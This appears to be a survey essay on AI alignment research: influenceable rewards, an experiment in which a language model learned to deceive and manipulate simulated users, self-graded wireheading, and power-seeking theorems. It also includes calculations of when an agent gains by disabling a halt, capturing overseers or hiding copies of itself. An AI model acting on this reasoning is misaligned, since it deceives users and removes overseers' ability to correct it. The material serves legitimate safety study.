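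Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that optimises the reward function people would have arrived at if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The agent cannot gain by trying to change that function, but it may still have an incentive to learn what the function is, and could interrogate someone forcefully to find out. It may also ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the harmless policy.

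Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how much depends on whose values the designers fix. They extend the Markov decision process with a second kind of state, θ, which covers anything in a person's mind that affects how she evaluates events, including beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ. A reward function is influenceable if the AI can make it develop differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing.

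In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. While Bob is unpersuaded, he scores being shown them at −100. Showing them turns him into a believer, who scores them at +100. If the AI leaves him alone for a step, he becomes unpersuaded again. Suppose that leaving him alone always scores 0 and that there are three steps. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to score the AI's behaviour, with these results:

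| Whose judgement counts | Score for showing theories at every step to an initially unpersuaded Bob | Best plan if Bob starts unpersuaded | Best plan if Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | show them | show them |
| Bob at the end | 300 | show them | show them |
| Bob at the start | −300 | leave him alone | show them |
| Bob as he would have been at each step without the AI | −300 | leave him alone | show them once, then stop |
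| Bob now, with the AI planning one step ahead | −100 for the first step | leave him alone | show them |
| Bob at each step, but the AI may not change how his views develop | not allowed | leave him alone | leave him alone |
| one version of Bob, chosen by the designers | −300 or 300 | depends on the choice | depends on the choice |
| every version of Bob, none of whom may lose by the AI's presence | not allowed | leave him alone | leave him alone |

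Carroll and colleagues associate the first row with recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, which count clicks as they happen. They associate the second with the usual way of training language models, which uses people's comparisons of finished answers. The third row corresponds to planning by the current reward function when that function is a person's judgement. Planning this way protects Bob if he starts unpersuaded, but keeps him a believer if he starts as one.

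Judging outcomes only by a person's initial values can even push the person away from those values. In another of their examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that counts only his initial judgement gets him to become a poet and keeps him at it, however miserable he is.

Planning further ahead can also strengthen or weaken an agent's incentive to influence people. If each step is judged by Bob's views at that step, influencing him is worthwhile only from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple class of cases that if people give higher average rewards after being influenced, a long enough horizon always makes influence worthwhile. Clickbait, by contrast, wins attention immediately but erodes trust, so a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

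They conclude that all eight methods either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious. The last, which they propose themselves, allows an AI to influence someone only if every version of that person would approve. In Bob's case, this leaves the AI with nothing to do. The mathematics alone cannot identify the right method, because the same numbers could describe a different situation in which the influence seems good for Bob. Therapy and teaching also change what people want, and that is often their purpose.

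### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what language models learn when users sometimes reward harmful replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the model held many conversations, and a simulated user scored its replies from 1 to 10. The best-scoring sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on both groups, then repeated the process with the updated model.

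They used about 128,000 different conversation openings, in four kinds of setting:

- In therapy conversations, the user strongly wanted to do something harmful, such as drink or steal. The model learned to encourage this and sometimes gave advice on how to do it.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed but the user could not see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had not tried, or to talk the user out of the trip.
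- In advice conversations, the user was wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the proportion who went ahead.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

The model was almost entirely harmless at first, except in some advice conversations, but the harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. The method did not specifically encourage exploration, so the model found better-scoring replies only through random variation. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

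In these runs every user rewarded harmful replies. That is unrealistic, especially in therapy, where many people value difficult truths. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two kinds of therapy user. "Gameable" users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, and their background notes implied they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The other users gave sensible feedback, and their notes described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating the other 98% properly. The result held when the notes did not mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

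A calculation shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose the 2% of users who are gameable rate a harmful reply 9 and an honest one 5, while everyone else rates them 2 and 8. If the model cannot tell users apart, switching to harmful replies changes its average score by 0.02 × 4 − 0.98 × 6, or about −5.8 points. If it can tell them apart, giving harmful replies only to the gameable users raises the average by 0.08, a tiny gain that no loss among other users offsets.

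Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the model's results on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned instead to steer users away from booking, which the judge was worse at detecting.

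Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. When only 2% of users had been gameable, the scores did not differ.

The experiment's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The booking tool always failed, and the simulated advice-seekers enjoyed the harmful things they tried, so the results show what such training can produce but not how often it would do so in real use. Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which real people gave the feedback and models learned to mislead them on factual and coding questions. Paid raters should be harder to exploit individually than users, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will score it.

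### Is reward the agent's goal?

It is natural to describe the therapy model as wanting approval. Alex Turner, one of the researchers who developed attainable utility preservation, objects to this way of thinking about reinforcement learning. In a simple method, each reward changes the policy's parameters like this:

change = η · (reward − baseline) · ∇ log π(action)

The last term is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, η sets the size of the step, and the baseline is a running average of past rewards. Reward determines how strongly training reinforces whatever the agent just did. The formula does not require the agent to represent reward, let alone pursue it. If the coffee robot never touched the tablet in 10,000 evenings of training, no update reinforced touching it, however much reward touching it would have brought.

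On this view, an agent may understand that tampering would bring reward but decline to do it, just as a monk may know that a drug would feel wonderful but refuse it because it would change what he cares about. Cases of goal misgeneralisation support part of the objection. The agent that ran to the coin's old location had been rewarded for collecting coins, but training had given it a tendency to go to a particular place.

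Cohen replies that some tasks cannot be done well without deliberately seeking reward. For example, an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games must notice what raises the score, form theories about why, and act on them to do well. It could then find the same strategy useful in other tasks. People do not maximise the activity of their brains' reward systems, but Cohen considers this weak evidence about agents shaped by reward alone, because people have innate drives as well as learned ones. The argument also does not require reward to be the agent's ultimate aim, since an agent that pursues reward for some further reason would still look for ways to get more of it.

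The reply is strongest for agents that learn new tasks during use or that plan with an explicit model of future reward. It is weaker for a policy that developers freeze after training, since the policy can do familiar tasks well by repeating behaviour it has already learned. The two sides also partly agree, since Quintin Pope, who shares Turner's view, expects that an advanced AI would probably want control of its reward button anyway, to stop people from using it to change the AI's values.

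*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested a very simple form of control over reward. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In the first condition, the reward came from an external measure of quality. In the second, the model also graded its own work, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was used as the reward.

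When Llama's own grades set its reward in the summarisation task, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while measured quality stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under external reward. The models' summarisation grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Inflation was only about 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and exploit its reward at the same time.

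Africa and Ting also prove that if one action always brings the maximum reward of 1, and honest work brings at most r, exploiting the reward brings at least 1 − r more at every step. This result describes the best policy for the reward as implemented. It does not imply that training will find this policy, or that a model following it has reward as its goal. In the experiment, a high grade was easy to produce by chance, and training then reinforced it. Turner's and Cohen's accounts predict this outcome equally well.

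Williams and colleagues gave their therapy model a private scratchpad to examine its reasoning. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written, and rarely stated an openly harmful motive. This looks more like a trained tendency that the model rationalises than a plan to collect thumbs-up. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

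A more informative test would give a trained model a way to get reward that had never come up in training and see whether the model used it without further training. A model that had only learned to flatter gullible users would have no particular reason to use it, but one that sought approval would. The approval-seeking model could also keep finding new ways to influence people after its developers had trained away the old ones.

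## What makes a person an obstacle

Whether a person is an obstacle to an agent depends on which of the person's abilities we consider. For example, a coffee robot's owner can both rate its work and switch it off. Her ratings supply the robot's reward, but switching it off would stop it from delivering any more coffee.

### With her and without her

Let x be something a person can do, such as pressing a switch. V(with x) is the agent's best expected score among plans that leave her able to do x. V(without x) is its best expected score if she were unable to do x and everything else were the same.

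obstruction(x) = V(without x) − V(with x)

A person is an obstacle to an agent in a given respect, such as her presence in a hallway, if the agent's best plan would score higher without it, and a resource if the plan would score lower. When the coffee robot loses points for collisions, its best plan is to ask the guest in the hallway to move, which has an expected score of 5.75 points. The robot would score 7 if the hallway were empty, so the guest's presence obstructs it by 1.25 points.

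One person can be both a resource and an obstacle. Suppose a plan earns an agent 100 points if it succeeds and nothing otherwise. On its own, the agent succeeds half the time. An engineer's help raises that to 95%, but she also halts the plan one time in ten, for reasons unrelated to how well it is going.

| | She can halt the plan | She cannot halt the plan |
|---|---|---|
| She helps | 85.5 | 95 |
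| She does not help | 45 | 50 |

If she left, the agent would expect 50 points instead of 85.5, so on balance she is a resource worth 35.5 points. But her power to halt the plan lowers the agent's expected score by 9.5 points. The agent would do best if she stayed and kept helping but could not halt the plan.

The definition doesn't include what the agent could lose by acting against her, so an obstacle may not be worth removing. Suppose the agent can try to disable the halt, but she will cancel the plan if she notices. If she notices with probability p, the expected value of trying is 95(1 − p), which exceeds the 85.5 expected from leaving the halt alone only when p is below 10%.

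She can also become a net obstacle without changing her behaviour. If the agent improved until it succeeded 90% of the time on its own, its expected score would be 90 points without her and still 85.5 with her.

### Obstacle, means or side effect

An agent that harms someone while pursuing a goal may be removing her, using her or ignoring her. Moral philosophers have studied these differences in human action. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended a version of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end needs a stronger justification than causing the same harm as a side effect. His version is based on what he called direct agency, in which someone deliberately involves a victim in something because her involvement serves his purpose, and that involvement leads to her harm. The harm itself need not be useful to him, as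 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains.

Quinn divided direct agency in two. Eliminative agency removes a difficulty that the victim presents, while opportunistic agency profits from her presence. Imagining the victim absent helps to tell them apart:

- The robot shoves the guest out of the hallway. Without her it would have had a clear path and no reason to shove anyone, so the shove is eliminative.
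- The robot pins her against a spring-loaded door to hold it open. Without her it would have scored lower, so this is opportunistic.
- The noise of the robot's motor ruins her phone call. Without her it would have done the same thing and scored the same, so this is a side effect.

The difference affects what the robot does if she tries to leave. In the first case her leaving helps it, in the second it has a reason to stop her, and in the third her leaving changes nothing.

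Quinn's version suits optimising agents because their plans seldom require harm as such. The robot needs an empty hallway, and hurting the guest doesn't raise its score. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) describes the same difficulty with human intentions. A pilot who bombs civilians to frighten a government into surrender needs them only to appear dead until it surrenders. If people intend only what their plans strictly require, hardly anyone intends harm. Quinn avoids this result because the pilot does intend the explosions to hit the civilians.

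Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, object that Quinn's definition covers too much. In their example, Jack would feel awkward asking Mary for a date in front of Sam, so he invents a story about music at a coffeehouse to get Sam to leave the library. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack's conduct fits the definition, though he hardly resembles the bomber. The example also shows how mild eliminative treatment can be. Ross (2015), in *On Killing Threats as a Means*, adds that a gangster can eliminate his neighbours as an obstacle by frightening them into moving or buying their houses.

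Philosophers disagree about whether removing people is less wrong than using them. Ross argues against Jonathan Quong, who thinks the difference helps explain why we may kill an innocent person who threatens our life but not a bystander. In one hard case, someone fleeing a maniac finds a bystander blocking a bridge. Pushing her off looks eliminative, yet it is plainly wrong. Quong replies that it is opportunistic, because the fugitive takes advantage of space that she has a claim to. By the counterfactual definition she is only an obstacle, whatever her claims, so the definition can help to predict what an agent will do to her but not to decide whether it wrongs her.

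### Switches, resources and rivals

People can obstruct an agent by stopping or altering it, by using resources it could use, or by building other agents that compete with it. A person may obstruct it in one of these ways but not the others. For example, a guest who charges her phone from a robot's only socket competes with it for electricity but may not know how to switch it off.

The best-known argument about the first source comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that harmless goals do not make an AI system harmless, because certain "drives" will appear unless designers counteract them. His example is a robot that plays chess. With its unstated premises filled in, the argument runs:

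- The robot chooses the actions that it predicts will win the most games.
- Once somebody has switched it off, it wins no more games.
- It can predict that somebody may switch it off, and it has some way to make this less likely.
- The games it would save are worth more than the effort, and nothing else in its objective counts against resisting.

The robot's best plan therefore includes resisting. Omohundro (2009) applies similar reasoning to changes of goal in *AGI-08 Talk*, a talk on the same paper. An agent that loves books has a reason to prevent anyone from giving it the goal of burning them, because it would then work against everything it now values. He allows for exceptions. For example, an agent might add a desire for retaliation to its own goals and let its opponents know, to deter them from harming it.

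Omohundro supports the first premise with an argument from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, wasting resources by its own standards. He expects self-modifying systems to remove such flaws until they behave as if maximising a utility function. This prediction applies less clearly to a system that cannot rewrite itself. The second premise matters only if the objective extends far enough into the future. A robot whose only objective is to win the current game loses nothing if someone switches it off after the game.

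Bostrom's argument is more general. In *The Superintelligent Will*, he lists five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: survival, keeping the same goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. His book *Superintelligence* applies this to people, who might be threats and are certainly made of usable matter. In premises:

- For a wide range of final goals and situations, these five things raise the chance of success.
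- Intelligent agents are likely to pursue whatever raises their chance of success.
- People can switch such an agent off or change its goals, and they hold resources it could use.

The conclusion is that many intelligent agents would have a reason to act against people's power or possessions. Other reasons may outweigh it, as the engineer's help outweighs her interruptions. Several theorems and much criticism concern how wide a range of goals would give agents this reason.

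The third source of obstruction would remain even if people could no longer threaten an AI directly. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligent AI would have a reason to stop people from building another one, which might take a share of the resources or destroy the first AI. The AI does not control when people might succeed, so it may have to act before it is ready. The same reasoning applies to a group of such AIs that have agreed to divide resources, since each newcomer would reduce their shares.

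These sources call for different actions. The agent could hide a copy of itself to deal with the switch, and destroy the factories that make advanced chips to prevent rivals. It could also end the obstruction from rivals without acting against people, by becoming so powerful that no newcomer could inconvenience it. Competition for resources is harder to end without acting against people, because they need some of those resources to live.

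### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model of the argument about resources. Their universe consists of n regions, each in some state sᵢ. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region. Actions can use up resources, such as energy or tools, and can produce new ones. The agent's utility depends on the final state of each region:

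U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region whose term never changes. Regions affect one another only through the resources the agent moves between them.

Suppose people live in region h and the agent is indifferent to what happens there. A "cheap lunch", such as building solar panels, is a course of action in a region that may use resources at first but eventually yields more than it used. The first theorem shows that if a cheap lunch in region h is compatible with one of the agent's best strategies, at least one best strategy gathers resources there. The second theorem shows that if those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best strategy gathers resources there.

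The third theorem extends this to agents that care about region h to some extent. Let Δ be the difference in the agent's utility between the best and worst states of region h, and let G be the extra utility that the region's resources would make possible elsewhere. Every best strategy gathers resources from region h if

G > Δ

If an agent values a region's best state 10 points above its worst but can gain 15 points by using the region's resources elsewhere, it will take them even if that ruins the region. An agent therefore has to care enough about people, relative to what it could do with their resources, to leave them alone.

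Gathering resources need not harm anyone. Putting a solar panel on an unused roof would count as gathering resources under the theorems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world called the Bit Universe to show how gathering resources could become destructive. Each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can permanently destroy a digit to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a digit. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

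Suppose region h contains 0101, the only other region contains 0000, and the agent gives region h a weight of zero. The agent can leave region h alone, burn two of the four 0s in the other region and flip the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns all of region h instead, it can flip all four, for a score of 4. If the agent cares about region h, it will still burn or flip essentially every 0 there. People who liked the pattern 0101 lose it in both cases, because the agent's preferences about their region differ from theirs.

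In the model, an agent leaves resources untouched only if gathering them would use more resources than it yields, even when there are plenty elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider this unlikely on Earth, where each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds on average about 100 million joules in living matter. The model therefore counts against some critics' reply that a powerful AI would leave people alone because resources are so plentiful in space.

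The model has three acknowledged limits. Its agent always finds the best strategy, so the theorems do not show when a less capable agent would begin to behave this way. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model cannot easily represent someone switching it off. Finally, the model includes other people's reactions only by assuming that the agent can predict them, although the effort needed to overcome their resistance may determine whether taking their resources is worthwhile.

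### People as trading partners

Agents can also obtain resources by trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss two writers who expected this to make powerful AI systems behave well. Hall argued in 2007 that AI systems would behave ethically to benefit from trade and comparative advantage, and Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation is useful for most goals.

The principle of comparative advantage is that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 designs or 50 repairs, and a technician can make 1 design or 5 repairs. The AI gives up 2 designs for each repair it makes, while she gives up only a fifth of a design. If the AI gives her 4 designs for 5 repairs, it ends up 6 designs ahead, because in the time those repairs would have taken it can make 10 designs. She gets 4 designs for an hour's work instead of the 1 she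 could have made herself.

This argument compares trading only with leaving each other alone, not with taking the other party's resources. If the AI could make 20 more designs an hour with the land and energy that keep the technician alive, it loses 14 designs an hour by trading with her instead of taking those resources. If it lost 1,000 designs because people resisted, it would make up the loss in about 71 hours. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that agents trade only while trade brings them more than force or other means. They accept that trade may bring more as long as a machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

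Bostrom similarly warns that designers might make promoting human welfare the best way for an agent to calculate digits of pi, but the agent would stop promoting it as soon as it expected that it could calculate more digits by destroying humanity.

The case for partnership is stronger while agents depend on people. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, measures this dependence by S, the score an agent would lose without the electricity, hardware, maintenance and other things that people supply. If d is the expected cost of people's power to stop it, successfully removing them changes its score by

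d − S

For the agent with the engineer, d is 9.5 and S is 45, so the agent would lose 35.5 points by removing her, even if doing so used no resources and was certain to work. As agents become more capable, they may need people less, which would reduce S.

Clark also points to employees and firms that depend on the people they answer to. They almost never try to remove those people, but they often make themselves hard to replace, lobby their regulators and withhold information. Being useful to an agent therefore protects people from removal better than it protects their control over the agent. The agent in the engineer example has good reason to keep her, but also a reason to make sure she never halts the plan.

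### A goal of welfare and the power of veto

Giving an agent the goal of human welfare might seem to solve the problem. Clark argues that it rules out removing people but does not rule out making their veto ineffective. By a veto he means the standing power to stop an agent, limit it or change its goal. If X* is the agent's expected score when nobody uses the veto, v the probability that somebody does, and L the average loss when that happens, the agent expects

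X* − vL

In the engineer example, this is 95 − 0.1 × 95, or 85.5. The agent can raise its expected score by lowering v, even if the switch still works.

An agent whose goal consists in people's welfare cannot achieve it by removing everyone. A goal that only mentions people may not protect them in this way. For example, an empty world would satisfy the goal of minimising human suffering. But even a true welfare goal may give the agent a reason to lower v, because the people who hold the veto also act on fear of lawsuits, commercial pressure and politics, and so may stop the agent when it is doing good. The agent could make itself indispensable or influence what these people believe, so that they never use the switch even though it still works.

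A fall in v can be a good or a bad sign. Clark calls it trust when overseers who are well informed and free to act use the veto less because the agent has behaved well. He calls it capture when they use it less because the agent has distorted their information or narrowed their options. A goal of welfare alone gives the agent no reason to prefer trust to capture, unless welfare is defined to include people's informed control.

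Clark gave the premises of the first part of this argument to eight frontier models, without his terminology, to see whether they could reach its conclusions. In 76 of 79 answers, the models concluded that possible intervention lowers the expected attainment of the goal. In 60, they concluded that the agent has a reason to make intervention less likely or less effective. This shows that current models can follow the reasoning when given the premises, but not that they act on it.

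Capturing the overseers does have a cost under a welfare goal, because manipulation harms them and their welfare counts too. Clark calculates whether this cost is large enough to deter the agent. Let ρ be the overseers' share of the population, and μ the fraction of an overseer's welfare that manipulation destroys, which is at most 1. Let N be the agent's net gain from capture as a fraction of X*, after subtracting the cost of the campaign, the risk of provoking an intervention and any loss of useful work from the overseers. The goal itself deters capture only if

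N ≤ μρ

Since μ is at most 1, this requires ρ ≥ N, meaning that the veto-holders' share of the population must be at least as large as the share of the goal that the agent would gain by capturing them.

Clark estimates that the staff of the leading AI laboratories and their regulators number about 20,000 in a world of 8.1 billion, so ρ is about 2.5 in a million. About 8.1 million people would have to hold the veto to deter a capture worth a thousandth of the goal. In a community of 10,000 where 200 members are overseers, the threshold would be 2%. If the goal covers only a product's users and none of the overseers are users, manipulating them causes no loss under the goal.

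The threshold depends on how the goal counts welfare. Clark assumes that it adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight. A goal that gives great weight to the worst-off could make harm to even one overseer decisive, and one that forbids manipulation outright would not weigh the harm at all. Clark also assumes that only the manipulated overseers lose. If living under an AI that nobody can hold to account is itself bad for people, capturing the overseers harms the whole population, so the total harm may be large even when there are few overseers. The harm also extends beyond the overseers if the AI manipulates the public to put pressure on them.

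The simple form of the threshold also treats the most the agent could achieve as equal to the population's entire welfare, which makes sense only for an AI that could transform the world. An AI that could add at most a millionth to human welfare would gain less than that from capture, and the harm to 20,000 overseers could be enough to deter it.

Clark does not estimate N, and if the losses from capture exceed the gains, the agent has no reason to attempt it. But meeting the threshold would not guarantee safety, because an agent could make the veto useless without manipulating anyone by moving its work to computers that people do not control. His argument is therefore more convincing as a warning that adding up welfare gives weak protection to a small group of overseers than as a prediction that agents will capture them.

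The most important assumption is that the agent sees no benefit in oversight. It must be certain of its goal and also expect overseers to catch none of its mistakes. If it expects them to catch some, the condition for deterrence becomes

N ≤ μρ + F

where F is the value of the corrections that it would lose by capturing them. F does not shrink when the overseers are few. An agent that is unsure of its objective has a further reason to keep the veto, which researchers have studied as the off-switch game.

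The result for the engineer can reverse if her corrections are valuable enough. Suppose that a failed plan loses 200 points instead of earning nothing, and that she halts every run that would have failed, which is 5% of all runs, along with another 5% that would have succeeded. The agent expects 90 points if she can halt it and 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200, or 85, if she can't. Her interruptions are now worth 5 points to the agent, so it has a reason to protect her access to the switch.

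Clark notes that this protection weakens as the agent becomes more competent. If only 1% of runs would fail and she still halted another 5% by mistake, the agent would expect 94 points with her power to halt and 97 without it, so that power would again make her an obstacle.

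## Whether most goals make people obstacles: the theorems and their critics

An engineer who can halt an agent's plan is an obstacle only if the agent's goal gives it a reason to keep going. She would help an agent whose goal was to be switched off. Omohundro and Bostrom expected most goals to provide such a reason, but they argued from examples rather than by counting goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) found a way to count them for agents in Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

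### Power as average attainable value

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as its ability to achieve a range of goals from there. For each reward function R in some distribution, they take the best return the agent could get starting from state s, written V*(s), and then average:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction stops the total from growing without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

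For example, suppose a household robot at its charging dock can either let its owner switch it off or go to the landing, which leads to the kitchen, the study and the garden. Being off and being in each of those three places are final states, so once the robot enters one, it stays there. The reward for each final state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The reward for being off averages 1/2. From the landing, the robot can choose the largest of three rewards, which averages 3/4. The robot therefore has more power on the landing than when it is off.

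We can't infer from this average what a robot with one particular reward function will do. Turner and colleagues therefore take a reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each action. Suppose the four final states are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in some order, and the robot maximises its long-run average reward, so the brief visit to the landing doesn't matter.

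| Final state worth 4 points | Number of orders | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| off | 6 | let the owner switch it off |
| kitchen | 6 | avoid shutdown |
| study | 6 | avoid shutdown |
| garden | 6 | avoid shutdown |

Avoiding shutdown is best in 18 of the 24 orders. The argument does not depend on the particular numbers. If a reward function makes being off the best final state, swapping the rewards for being off and for the kitchen makes the robot prefer the kitchen. Swapping with the study or the garden instead gives two more reward functions that favour staying on, so each function that favours shutdown has three counterparts that do not.

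The general theorem requires a symmetry, in which one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of the other once we relabel the states. Shutdown is a single state that the agent cannot leave, so any other state where the agent could remain serves as a copy of it, which is why the result covers so many environments. In the video game *Pac-Man*, a player who dies is stuck with one "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though the great majority have nothing to do with the game's score.

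The agent's planning horizon matters too. If the robot cares only about its next reward, it compares being off with being on the landing, and equally many orders rank each one higher. A move that leads to more power can also be optimal less often. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but with uniformly random rewards the first move is optimal only a third of the time.

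### From optimal agents to trained ones

The theorem covers agents that see the whole state and act optimally, and real agents rarely do either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. A decision-making method is retargetable if changing its parameters, such as the rewards, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If three settings would each send the robot to a different room and only one would send it to the off state, more settings keep the robot on than shut it down, even if it plans imperfectly.

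In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicted from these results that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He estimated at the time that, unless the field changed course, unaligned AI had about a 70% chance of wiping out humanity within fifty years.

However, training shapes what an agent learns to pursue, and developers do not choose reward functions by shuffling them. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only goals that fit an agent's training, meaning reward functions under which its behaviour in training was optimal. Suppose developers train a robot in a house and then move it to a warehouse, from which it can reach none of the states it visited in training. The values its learned goal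 gives to states in the warehouse did not affect its behaviour in the house, so shuffling those values produces other goals that fit the training equally well.

The same kind of counting now applies to the warehouse. If there are n states that the robot can reach and keep revisiting, and it is sufficiently far-sighted, the fraction of training-compatible goals that lead it to avoid shutdown is at least

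n / (n + 1)

With nine such states, this is 90%.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that rewards are never negative, and their argument depends heavily on this assumption. In their model, an agent that is switched off receives the off state's reward once and nothing afterwards. If rewards could be negative, a coffee robot that lost a point at every time step, in a warehouse where nobody wanted coffee, would do best to let someone switch it off immediately.

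They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, and that training picks this goal uniformly at random from those compatible with training. The agent that ran to the coin's old location is a reason to doubt the second assumption, because its learned goal, though wrong, was simple and closely resembled the intended one. If training generally favours goals of some particular kind, the proportion of compatible goals that favour avoiding shutdown is a poor guide to the probability that a trained agent will avoid it. The extension to trained agents depends on the assumption of a random draw, which Krakovna and Kramar list among those that need further study.

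### Whether one agent's power costs another's

A robot that avoids shutdown treats its owner as an obstacle in one respect, but it need not take anything else from her. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they concede that they do not formally understand "if, when, or why" agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others.

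People can sometimes have power without competing for it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering pizza who would all go along with anyone's suggestion. Each has complete power over the toppings, since each could get any result just by asking. They become rivals when they want different things and stop deferring to each other.

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, measured this rivalry in a simulated maze with 31 cells. One agent stood for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The researchers first trained the human agent on each of a set of random reward functions. They then froze its policies and trained the AI agent to maximise its own random rewards in response. This order represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behaviour seems fixed. The two agents'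 rewards were statistically independent, so their goals were neither shared nor opposed.

Harris and Suo adapted Turner and colleagues' definition of power to two agents and calculated each agent's power for every combination of positions. They then measured the correlation between the two agents' power. A correlation of −1 would mean that positions giving one agent more power always gave the other proportionately less.

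| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although the agents' goals were unrelated. With short horizons and shared cells, for example, the human agent's power in one position was 0.680 when the AI agent stood in a corridor and 0.653 when it stood at a junction, where the AI agent had more options.

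Preventing the agents from sharing a cell had opposite effects at the two horizons. Short-sighted agents both lost power when they were next to each other, so both benefited from keeping apart. A far-sighted AI agent could use its body as a barrier. It had the most power when positioned to trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor, where the human agent had particularly little power. Harris and Suo report that signs of this option appeared quite abruptly as they raised γ above about 0.9, though they did not publish the data.

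So an agent can gain from restricting someone even if its goals have nothing to do with hers. But the set-up favours conflict. Each reward depends on the positions of both agents, so the AI agent's movements affect the human agent's score even when they can walk through each other. The human agent also never learns to respond to the AI. And the experiment measured average power, so it does not show how many goals would make trapping the human agent the best plan. Two agents with separate mazes would have had no reason to obstruct each other, so how far the result applies to people depends on whether their goals involve the same parts of the world as the AI's.

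### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

Philosophers have objected to the step from these results to predictions of disaster. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that arguments about instrumental convergence tend to merge:

- Goal realization: some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
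- Goal pursuit: a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

The first claim does not imply the second, because agents usually have several goals. More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The second claim does not imply the third either. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank for money, and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power but do not obliterate every competitor, perhaps because they give at least modest weight to the welfare of foreigners.

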